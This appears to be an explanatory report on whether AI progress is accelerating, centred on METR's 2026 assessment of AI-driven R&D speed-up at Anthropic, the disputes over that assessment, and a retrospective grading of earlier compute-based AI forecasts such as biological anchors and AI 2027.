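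The same ability also helps defenders, so two countries could face the same model with the same score and suffer very different losses, depending on who got access first and how quickly their hospitals and water companies install updates.

Security companies have warned about attackers using AI. The Decoder reports that Palo Alto Networks expects models like Mythos to change cybersecurity fundamentally. The company sells protection against such attacks, so its warning is weaker evidence than a count of successful break-ins would be. To estimate the risk, a regulator would need that count, the resulting losses, and how long flaws take to fix once discovered. These figures can get better or worse while training compute and benchmark scores stay the same.

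## Can AI progress speed up when compute growth does not?

Benchmark scores began to rise faster in 2024 without a matching change in training compute. Since then, AI systems have taken on some of the research used to improve AI, so progress might speed up again even if training runs keep growing at the same rate. The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which gave METR access to some of its internal records in the second half of 2026.

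### METR's investigation at Anthropic

METR published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to a news site's summary, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews with employees and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

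*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to the models. METR also learned when each model became available to most of Anthropic's staff. Those dates matter because a model can help with research for months before the public hears of it.

METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as they did in the earlier period, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

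The interval doesn't cover all the uncertainty. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests that this last number may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of its competitors.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It guesses that AI itself accounts for most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%, and that other factors probably played a larger part when it began in late 2025. AI systems could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of model training entirely on their own, though researchers described "signs of life".

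Outsiders can't check the 80%. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. The missing material includes intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details about forecasts and what might hold research back. Publishing all of it might not have settled the matter, because METR says much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

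### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers far more than twice as productive. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version. The argument starts from the doubled pace and has three further steps.

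The first step separates algorithms from training compute. Capability depends on effective compute, the product of the two, so on a logarithmic scale their growth rates add up. If training compute keeps growing as before, algorithms have to improve by more than twice the old rate to double the total. The factor is

2 + (growth from training compute) / (growth from algorithms)

where both growth rates are the old ones. If the two used to contribute equally, algorithms must now improve three times as fast. If algorithms used to contribute twice as much as compute, the factor is 2.5. Cotra thinks 2.5 to 3 is reasonable, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because nobody knows exactly how large the speed-up is or how much of it AI caused.

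With earlier estimates of 5-fold yearly growth in compute and a 10-fold yearly gain in efficiency (Ho's best guess), this formula gives a factor of 2.7. The factor multiplies the logarithm of the yearly efficiency gain, so the gain itself would have to rise from 10-fold to 500-fold. That is well above even MIRI's 60-fold average for catching up. Such a rise is possible, but an index point may also take less effective compute to gain than it used to, for instance because reinforcement learning most improves performance on the kind of task that benchmarks contain. In that case, the estimate of 2 to 3 is too high, and so is everything calculated from it.

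In the second step, Cotra assumes that researchers' labour and the compute they use for experiments matter equally:

speed of algorithmic progress = labour^0.5 × experiment compute^0.5

The multiples here are relative to what each quantity would have been without AI's help. If experiment compute stays on its old path, making algorithms improve twice as fast takes four times the labour, and making them improve three times as fast takes nine times. Cotra therefore arrives at a 4- to 9-fold increase in labour.

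The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. When research speeds up, the easy improvements run out sooner, so it takes more and more labour just to hold the new pace. The number of human researchers grows about as fast as before, so AI has to supply the extra labour. Cotra guesses that the necessary increase is about tenfold after several months of fast progress, but stresses that it could be substantially more or less.

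Cotra compares a tenfold increase in this sense to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes in the outside world. This would add much more than giving each researcher nine assistants, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one.

The estimate is close to that of Anthropic staff, who informally put their own speed-up from internal models at about 12-fold, but this is weak support. In a May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR itself criticised the company's staff survey, partly because people find it hard to judge such gains accurately.

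More objective measures exist, but none gives the number Cotra needs. Anthropic found that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain. Thomas Kwa of METR argued that, under standard economic assumptions, the increase still implies that coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive.

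METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment that avoids self-reports. METR randomly assigned people to work with either Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or its newer Fable 5, and gave everyone eight hours to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. Those with Fable 5 reached the other group's eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up. That is a large gain from switching to a newer model, but METR tested only one task, and a computer can time the result of that task. The experiment also had no group working without AI, so it can't show the total gain from using AI.

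### Did Anthropic adopt reinforcement learning late?

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that a pseudonymous writer began in 2024, gives a simpler explanation: the 2024 jump in the industry's rate of progress was mostly a jump at OpenAI, which then led the field for a while. Anthropic's models show no speed-up until late 2025. That speed-up looks much like OpenAI's, with the rate of progress suddenly roughly doubling and then staying about constant.

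In this reading, each company sped up once, when it began using reinforcement learning on a large scale, and Anthropic did so later. nostalgebraist points out that nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because agents in 2024 weren't good enough. The frontier is also not moving four times as fast as it originally did, as it should be if AI assistance had added a second doubling.

The comparison also weakens one argument for METR's view, because OpenAI's faster pace lasted too, and it began before agents could have helped much. The argument is that a fast pace that lasts a year seems to need a continuing cause, such as AI systems that keep getting more useful.

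METR partly agrees, saying that other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. The dispute is mainly about what has kept progress fast since then.

Unreleased models provide some evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Mythos appeared and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. In his view, adding the internal models rules out that explanation and raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. But nostalgebraist claims that the slope itself changed once, which the internal models don't refute.

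dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times steeper also fits the data quite well. With so few models, the same points can support different accounts of when the pace changed and by how much.

Future scores could help show whether progress is speeding up. On dprkay's reading of the chart, Anthropic is now gaining 29 AECI points a year. If that rate stays constant, its best model will gain about 14.5 points in six months. If the rate instead rises steadily and doubles over a year, the model will gain about 18.1 points in the first six months. That 3.6-point difference is small, given that two apparent versions of the same model differ by 1.6 or 1.7 points, so it could take most of a year to tell whether the rate is rising.

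If the rate of AI progress kept rising, a single switch to reinforcement learning would be a hard way to explain it. A constant rate would be less informative, because Cotra thinks that even sustaining a doubled pace requires increasing help from AI.

Comparing parts of the training process would be quicker. Reinforcement learning happens in post-training, so adopting it should do little to make pre-training more efficient. AI assistance should help with both pre-training and post-training, since researchers in each write code and run experiments. METR saw data on pre-training and on reinforcement learning, but the published report omits the estimates of algorithmic progress that would show whether both sped up.

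OpenAI is another useful case because it had its reinforcement-learning speed-up in 2024 and has strong coding agents of its own. If AI assistance matters as much as METR believes, OpenAI should show a second speed-up around the time its agents became comparably useful. If nostalgebraist is right, it should show one only if it found some other new method.

### Do faster researchers run out of compute?

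Even if AI has made researchers much more productive, they still have to test their ideas on chips. In the model that Whitfill and colleagues used, time horizons can grow twice as fast only if compute does too, for instance by growing 9-fold a year instead of 3-fold.

In Cotra's formula, extra labour always speeds up algorithmic progress, though by less and less. With no extra experiment compute, ten times the labour makes algorithms improve about 3.2 times as fast, and a hundred times the labour makes them improve ten times as fast. A stricter model would treat labour and compute like bicycle frames and wheels, where more frames are useless without more wheels.

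Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks METR's findings rule out a strict bottleneck, in which the slower-growing input always sets the pace. Under such a bottleneck, faster labour should have changed little, yet progress roughly doubled. But the findings don't rule out a bottleneck that appears later, which Davidson always found the most plausible kind. Some methods may also work only in larger training runs.

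Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Davidson counts this as some evidence against the later bottlenecks. The finding is hard to weigh because Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

Davidson's inference also assumes that compute growth did not speed up. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, but Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that this finding does not extend to experiment compute. When researchers can write and launch experiments faster, each extra chip becomes more valuable, so Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them more chips.

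Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45. If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the acceleration and compute for 45%. METR attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI, and Tadepalli uses this ratio to divide that 80% into 44% for AI and 36% for experiment compute.

Cotra's calculation also changes if experiment compute rises in step with labour. Making algorithms improve two to three times as fast would then take only two to three times the labour, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. The 4- to 9-fold range assumes that researchers have no more compute than they would have had anyway.

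Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives and has no figures for it. The main weakness, described in Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, is that the split assumes Anthropic can get more compute without the price rising. In practice, the company has to buy scarce chips or take them away from training and customers. By the post's numbers, though, AI's share would reach 80% only if the cost of additional compute rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling. Anthropic did have more money to spend, since its revenue has been growing about 10-fold a year, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*

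Part of the disagreement may be over what counts as an effect of AI. METR could have included the effect of the extra chips, because the researchers couldn't have used them without AI assistance. If so, the 80% and the 44% might describe the same events. The policy consequences would still differ, because under Tadepalli's version governments could slow the acceleration by limiting research compute.

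AI could also make up for scarce compute by choosing better experiments. If a model could learn the same thing from experiments that used half as much compute, the effect would be the same as doubling the compute for experiments. In Greenblatt's formula, that would make software progress about 37% faster.

How much a frontier developer could save this way is unclear. Some ideas fail only at large scale, so good judgement can't always replace a large test. Models may also be better at investigating an assigned problem than at coming up with a new method. That would fit METR's finding that people at Anthropic still had to take part in the most important work.

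### An unchanged compute curve and an earlier arrival

Suppose a dangerous capability needs 100 times today's compute with today's methods. If compute grows 5-fold and efficiency grows 10-fold each year, the capability is 14 months away. If faster efficiency gains double the overall pace, it is seven months away, but a regulator who tracks only training compute sees the same 5-fold yearly growth in both cases.

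The regulator may also learn of the change late. Anthropic's acceleration dates from around October 2025, and METR published its estimate about a year later. By then, Anthropic could have reached a capability that was two years away at the old pace in October 2025.

Regulators can take little reassurance from the fact that the evidence covers only one company. A single fast developer can shorten the time everyone has before new AI capabilities arrive, even though the industry's average pace might barely change.

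Progress could also slow again with no change in the growth of compute, if the recent speed-up came from a new training method whose benefits eventually run out. Someone who extended METR's estimate for several years would then expect dangerous capabilities too early.

If Tadepalli is right, a company that wants to speed up its research needs many more chips for experiments. Outside researchers can partly check for such a speedup by estimating the company's total number of chips, even when its largest training run stays the same size. But they can't see how many of those chips are used for experiments, and a company could speed up without more chips by choosing its experiments better.

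### Anthropic's threshold for pace

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary safety commitments, contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra describes the version in force since July 2026, the threshold is met only if Anthropic observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and if it is plausible that AI's automation of research caused the acceleration, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs. A model can't meet the threshold just by using a certain amount of compute.

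Anthropic said in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra concludes from METR's report that Anthropic already has.

Anthropic was more reassuring in public than in private. According to Brinsa, the company said in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI had sped up its research by a large amount, but less than twofold. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

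Because the policy's threshold depends on what caused the acceleration, whether Anthropic has met it depends on how the disputes over METR's report are resolved. If nostalgebraist is right, a new training method doubled Anthropic's pace, so the threshold was not met. In Tadepalli's account, extra compute produced over a third of the acceleration, and Anthropic would have to decide whether that share counts as an effect of AI.

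A threshold based on the pace of AI progress has a clear advantage over the 10^26 FLOP threshold in the Californian and New York laws, because better algorithms don't make it obsolete. But it is much harder to apply, because outsiders can estimate a training run's compute from chips and electricity but have no comparable way to measure how fast a company's unreleased models are improving. The measured pace also depends on the scale used, since index points have no natural size. METR also warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

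Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how much of their research AI performs, how well they oversee their AI agents, and how they allocate compute. Anthropic gives its current figures and plans to let outside evaluators from several organisations monitor them. Compute figures that separated experiments from final training runs would provide much of the evidence needed to test Tadepalli's claim. However, evaluators would need dependable access to monitor the figures. Bot Mutiny reports that, partway through METR's visit, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety.

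## How did earlier forecasts built on compute fare?

A forecast based on computing power can be wrong about how fast that power will grow or about what it will make possible. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that by about 2010 supercomputers would perform 10 trillion operations per second, his estimate for the human brain, and that human-level AI would arrive with them. Supercomputers reached that speed before 2010, but human-level AI did not follow. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky cited this failed prediction in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) to argue against later forecasts. Five forecasts made since 2018 have most influenced the current debate.

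### OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling (2018)

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5-fold a year. Compute rose more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero. Doubling every two years, the usual reading of Moore's law, would have given a sevenfold increase. OpenAI wrote that people should prepare for systems far beyond those of 2018 as long as the trend continued, but it did not attach a date to any capability.

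Growth fell below the trend almost at once. CSET calculated that one of the largest models of 2020, evidently GPT-3, used 600,000 times as much compute as the 2012 classifier, so the record had only about doubled since AlphaGo Zero. Doubling every 3.4 months would have meant nearly 700-fold growth in the 32 months between AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* notes evidence that the trend was already breaking when OpenAI published it. One likely reason is that the trend line ended at AlphaGo Zero, which had played millions of games against itself and used an exceptional amount of compute for its time.

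Within two months, Carey (2018) asked in *Interpreting AI compute trends* how long such growth could last. In *AI and Compute*, Lohn and Musser (2022) explained that it couldn't last long because training was expensive, AI chips were in short supply, and very large runs caused congestion in the data passing between processors.

Cost alone would have stopped OpenAI's trend from continuing to July 2025. AlphaGo Zero took roughly 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, and extending the trend from there gives a run of about 2.6 × 10^31 FLOP by that date. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, that run would cost $18 trillion, more than half of what the United States produces in a year. Grok 4, released that month, took 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

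Lohn and Musser were therefore right about the trend they examined. But growth slowed to about 4- or 5-fold a year, which is still very fast. CSET's later *Summary of Scaling AI* went further and said that demand for the largest models seemed to be slowing, but training Grok 4 then took about 25 times as much compute as training GPT-4.

### Cotra's biological anchors (2020)

Ajeya Cotra made the best-known attempt to use compute growth to predict when transformative AI (TAI) will arrive. She wrote *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* in 2020 for Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker that funds work on AI risk. In a 2021 AXRP interview, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she defined TAI as software that makes the economy grow ten times faster, so that it doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25.

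Cotra's report estimates when a developer could afford enough compute to train such a model. The amount needed was hard to estimate because nobody had built one. She took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation had gone into producing it. Several answers are defensible, so she used six and weighted them by plausibility. All six assume the training methods of 2020.

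| Anchor | What it counts | Central estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Training a brain-like network when feedback takes up to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | Training a network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-like network, feedback takes up to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
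| Long horizon | Brain-like network, feedback takes up to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six estimates are far too low.

The three horizon anchors carry most of the weight. Cotra first estimated how many operations the brain performs per second and assumed that a transformative model would need about as many to process a second's worth of experience. The usual ratio of parameters to operations in existing networks then gave the size of the model, and scaling laws gave the number of training examples for that size. The last factor was the length of an example:

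training compute = operations per second of experience × number of examples × seconds of experience per example

The length of an example depends on how long it takes to tell whether a change to the model has helped. This takes about a second for a model that predicts the next word, but might take months for one that learns to run a research project. Cotra considered this length the largest source of uncertainty in her report.

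The other half of the calculation estimates what developers can afford. Cotra expected spending to rise rapidly up to 2025. She assumed that after 2025 the price of compute would halve every two and a half years, spending on the largest run would double every two years until it reached 1% of the biggest economy's output, and algorithmic efficiency would double every two to three years. Together, these rates make effective compute grow about 2.5-fold a year.

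The report gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and 78% by 2100. A simplified calculation gives a date close to the 2052 median. The medium-horizon compute estimate is about 10^11 times the 3 × 10^23 FLOP used to train GPT-3. At 2.5-fold growth a year from 2020, reaching that level would take ln(10^11)/ln(2.5), or about 28 years, until 2048.

### Cotra's revision and her critics

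In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra gave transformative AI a 15% chance by 2030 and 35% by 2036, and moved her median to 2040. She had originally pictured a model that could do almost any remote job, but now thought that automating most AI research would be enough, because faster research would soon produce the other abilities. Because programming experiments give quick feedback, she found the short-horizon anchor more plausible. She had also underestimated by nearly a factor of ten how much compute a dollar bought in 2020. Most of the revision was about how much compute the first transformative model would need, and little was about how fast compute was growing.

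Commenters on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* noted that the Chinchilla result of 2022, which favoured smaller networks and more data, moved the forecast date later in Cotra's framework, because a network of brain-like size now seemed to need more examples. One commenter objected that a better way to use compute can't increase the compute a capability requires, since developers could go on using the old way. The objection seems right, because the framework fixes the size of the network in advance and so can't account for a discovery that a smaller one would do.

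Another commenter was surprised that Cotra's probability of transformative AI rose steeply up to 2040 but then only from 50% by 2040 to 60% by 2050. Cotra replied that the chance of success in any given year depends on how fast developers are adding resources. They could not keep raising their spending at the current pace for decades, so progress would probably slow if the boom ended without transformative AI.

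Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach. He argued that the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing a given level of knowledge requires. A forecaster can read only the first off a graph. In his essay, an imaginary Moravec replies that even two tenfold errors in the same direction would move his date by only seven years. The argument from compute growth also uses a logarithm, which makes large errors seem to matter little, but the real Moravec was still wrong by well over a decade.

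Yudkowsky also expected AI much sooner than Cotra did. *Biological Anchors*, a post on the psychiatrist Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that Yudkowsky gave the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously. Yudkowsky reasoned that if current methods would take until the 2050s, somebody would find better ones before then.

Cotra's question can be defended as setting only a soft upper limit on the date. Epoch AI describes training one giant model with 2020 methods as an unusually brute-force route, so a cleverer route could bring the date forward. On that reading, a date that proves too late is less of a failure. But Cotra also based her own best guess on the result, and a government can't tell from a soft upper limit how much earlier AI might arrive.

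### Which of Cotra's numbers was wrong?

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) concludes that Cotra got spending and the price of compute roughly right. Her main error was in algorithmic efficiency, which she had improving about 30% a year. Epoch AI later estimated about 200%, or 3-fold, a year. Over ten years, the first rate compounds to a 14-fold gain and the second to 59,000-fold.

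Cotra warned readers that she had spent less time on this part than on any other. Her main evidence was a study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. She then assumed a slower rate, partly because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a transformative model. That adjustment made the estimate worse, but it accounts for only about a third of the error on a logarithmic scale. The rest came from relying on image classifiers. Astral Codex Ten suggests that easy tasks show slower gains than hard ones. Gundlach and colleagues later found that some savings grow with the size of the training run, which could also explain the error because AlexNet was tiny by current standards.

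The writer nostalgebraist had noticed early on that Cotra's elaborate model depended on a few rough guesses, including one about algorithmic progress. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that the model was overconfident because it treated important rates as fixed. The model gave less than a 10% chance to a date as early as the one many forecasters now consider most likely.

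Correcting the growth rate changes the answer a lot. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold, the simplified calculation gives about ten years from 2020, or 2030. *Takeoff speeds update* (2025) made the same change in a more detailed model, which Tom Davidson built in 2023 to extend Cotra's. That model originally forecast that AI would automate the whole economy in about 2040. The new growth rates alone moved the date to late 2034.

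The update also assumed that 2024 models could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. This second change lowered the effective compute required for full automation from about 10^36 FLOP to 2 × 10^32. With both changes, the date became late 2028, or 2030 after averaging over several scenarios. About half of the total shift therefore comes from the 2.5% assumption, which the update itself calls hard to ground in evidence.

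Astral Codex Ten notes that a date of 2030 fits current opinion. That is weak support, because current opinion may also be wrong and neither 2030 nor Cotra's 2050 has arrived. Cotra's view has since moved far beyond her 2022 revision. In November 2026 she wrote that if the acceleration METR found at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

### Epoch AI's 4- to 5-fold trend (2022–2024)

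Epoch AI's forecasts were more modest. They extended the trend in training compute among many notable models, using a growth rate of about 4-fold a year in the 2022 forecast and 4- to 5-fold a year in the 2024 forecast.

The largest known training run at the time was Gemini Ultra's, from December 2023, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Nineteen months of growth at the recommended rates would bring the largest run to between 4.5 × 10^26 and 6.4 × 10^26 FLOP. Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is within that range.

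The match depends partly on the date chosen. In January 2025 the same calculation gave 2.2 × 10^26 to 2.9 × 10^26, but no known run had yet passed 10^26. Very large runs come at irregular intervals, so a good trend can look badly wrong for a year. That might be happening now. For December 2026 the rule gives 3 × 10^27 to 6 × 10^27, or 6 to 12 times Grok 4's compute. No public estimate is that high, though a secret run could be that large.

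Epoch AI probably did better than OpenAI because it used more models over a longer period, so one expensive system like AlphaGo Zero mattered less. Epoch's slower rate was also easier to pay for, because chips were getting cheaper and developers could cover the rest by spending about three times as much each year. OpenAI's trend would have required several times more than that.

It is too early to judge Epoch AI's August 2024 estimate that training runs of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, 400 times Grok 4's compute, would be feasible by 2030. If no run has yet exceeded Grok 4's compute, the largest run would have to grow about 4.5-fold every year to reach that size by the end of 2030.

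Another advantage of the trend as a forecast is that it predicts only compute, not capability. In 2024, someone could have predicted Grok 4's training compute almost perfectly without foreseeing that GPT-5 would match its capability with far less compute.

### Situational Awareness (2024)

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made claims about capability in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, where he counted orders of magnitude (tenfold increases) of effective compute. He estimated that training compute and algorithmic efficiency were each growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, or a little over 3-fold, so that effective compute was growing about 10-fold a year.

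He estimated what this growth would mean for ability by looking at the previous increase. He compared GPT-2, from 2019, to a preschooler and GPT-4, from 2023, to a bright high-school student, and put the increase between them at 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude. He expected 3 to 6 more by the end of 2027, with a best guess of about 5, and therefore a similar jump in ability. He also expected gains from what he called "unhobbling", such as letting models reason at length and use a computer. He found it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 models could do the work of an AI researcher.

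His forecast for data centres has held up well. He expected the largest cluster in about 2026 to have the equivalent of a million H100s and draw a gigawatt. Colossus 2 has the equivalent of about 1.5 million and draws just under a gigawatt.

Individual training runs have followed Aschenbrenner's trend less closely. At half an order of magnitude a year, the largest run should have used about 15 times GPT-4's compute by July 2025, and Grok 4 used about 25 times. The largest run should have reached about 75 times by December 2026, but Grok 4's is still the largest with a public estimate. Faster efficiency gains may have made up the difference. Ho's best guess is that efficiency grows 10-fold a year, or one order of magnitude, while Aschenbrenner's rate is half that.

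He was also right that methods outside pre-training would matter. OpenAI announced o1, which used such methods, three months after the essays appeared. But the success of these methods makes his sum harder to check, because newer efficiency estimates, such as Ho's, already include gains from post-training. Adding "unhobbling" to those estimates would count some of the same progress twice.

The weakest assumption is that equal increases in effective compute bring equal jumps in ability. Ability can't be measured in school ages, so nobody can say how much of the second jump has already happened. The Epoch Capabilities Index is a better-defined scale, but the points gained for each tenfold increase in training compute roughly doubled with reasoning models.

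His main prediction isn't due until the end of 2027. METR's work at Anthropic in October 2026 makes it look more plausible than it did in 2024, although people there still had to take part in the most important research.

### AI 2027 (2025)

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI employee, published *AI 2027*. The scenario describes month by month how AI might automate coding early in 2027 and become superintelligent by the end of that year.

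In the compute supplement to AI 2027, Romeo Dean forecast that the world's stock of AI chips, measured by performance, would grow about 2.25-fold a year through the end of 2027. He expected the leading company's share to rise as well, so that its own stock would grow 3.4-fold a year. In the scenario, that company has a public model trained with 10^27 FLOP in late 2025. The forecasters based their dates for new abilities mainly on evidence other than compute. They extrapolated METR's time horizons and estimated how much each generation of AI would speed up research on the next.

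Dean's chip forecast was slightly low, at least for 2025. Epoch AI estimates that world capacity tripled that year and OpenAI's quadrupled. The training run predicted in the scenario was probably too large. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) guessed that no leading company had trained anything substantially bigger than GPT-4.5, but they stressed that secrecy left them very uncertain.

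According to the same post, progress on the quantitative predictions was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, the software benchmark, was 74.5% in mid-2025 instead of the predicted 85%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion.

The overall grade depends on how much weight compute gets. Seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, and counting every prediction equally raises the average to 75% and the median to 84%, so the compute predictions were closer to what happened than most of the others. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average by category because, according to a footnote in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, most of their uncertainty was about how much capability a given amount of compute produces, and they could track capability directly.

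Forecasts are also hard to grade with a single percentage. METR's time horizons were growing at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the project's own model, but at only 66% of the pace shown on its published graph. The two figures differ because the graph contained an error.

By August, the estimated pace of real events had risen to 70% to 90% of the scenario's, according to Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. AI would reach their "automated coder" milestone in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace, or in early 2028 at 60%. They define the milestone as the point at which the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Some of the scenario's political predictions had failed. For example, in the scenario China's government merges the country's AI projects in mid-2026, but there was no sign of this.

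That update also relied less on converting compute into ability. Its preferred simple method starts from "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, and assumes that the extra speed doubles at regular intervals:

months to automated coder = doubling time × log2((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Here u is the present uplift and U is the uplift at the milestone. Kokotajlo's central guesses were 2 for u, 20 for U and five months for the doubling time, which give about 21 months, or May 2028. The formula does not include compute. The group's full model still uses effective compute, but *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says that treating training compute as a single number that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught".

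### The November 2026 revision

Three months later the group changed its forecast sharply, mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted METR's figures into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. AI accounted for 80% of a doubling, which on a logarithmic scale is 2^0.8, or about 1.7. By that measure, reality was five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

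Even the most aggressive version of the project's own model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November 2026. All the forecasters now think that a "superhuman AI researcher", a system that a company would rather keep than its human researchers, will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. In August, even Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

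They checked the new date in several ways. Extrapolating Anthropic employees' estimates of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028, and doing the same with the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated gives late 2027. Extending the recent rise in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing experiments, gives July or September 2027, depending on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in its inputs. The runs of their full model that matched METR's estimate gave a median of February 2027. The date moved later when they also required the speed-up to have been only 1.2-fold in May 2026.

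Most of these methods use data from Anthropic and several use the same METR report, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. The runs that remain after filtering the model come from a range of outcomes to which it had assigned a very low probability, so a mistake in METR's estimate or in the model's structure could easily select the wrong runs. The forecasters say they published quickly and may have made errors, but think it very unlikely that any would undermine their main conclusions.

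If nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic simply adopted large-scale reinforcement learning late, the revision goes too far. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) records several other forecasters who moved their dates forward after METR's report, and many sceptics.

The group's forecast dates moved later during 2025. Then, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, in three months. Revising a forecast on new evidence is sensible, but the growth of compute over those months would have given an outsider no reason to expect changes this large.

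### Errors about compute and errors about its results

The table separates the two kinds of error. It groups algorithmic efficiency with the results because efficiency changes what a given amount of compute can do. "Too fast" means the forecast predicted more growth or earlier capabilities than actually occurred, and "too slow" means the opposite.

| Forecast | Growth of compute | What compute would yield | Still to come |
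|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | Much too fast; the trend had broken by 2020 | No specific prediction | Nothing |
| Cotra, 2020 | Spending and prices about right | Much too slow on algorithmic efficiency | Median of about 2050, later 2040 |
| Epoch AI, 2022–2024 | About right until mid-2025, perhaps too fast since | No specific prediction | Runs of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030 |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Data centres about right; largest known run now behind | Probably too slow on algorithmic efficiency | AI that can do an AI researcher's work by the end of 2027 |
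| *AI 2027*, 2025 | Chips slightly too slow; largest run probably too fast | Somewhat too fast on benchmarks; too slow on research speed-up if METR is right | Superintelligence by the end of 2027 |

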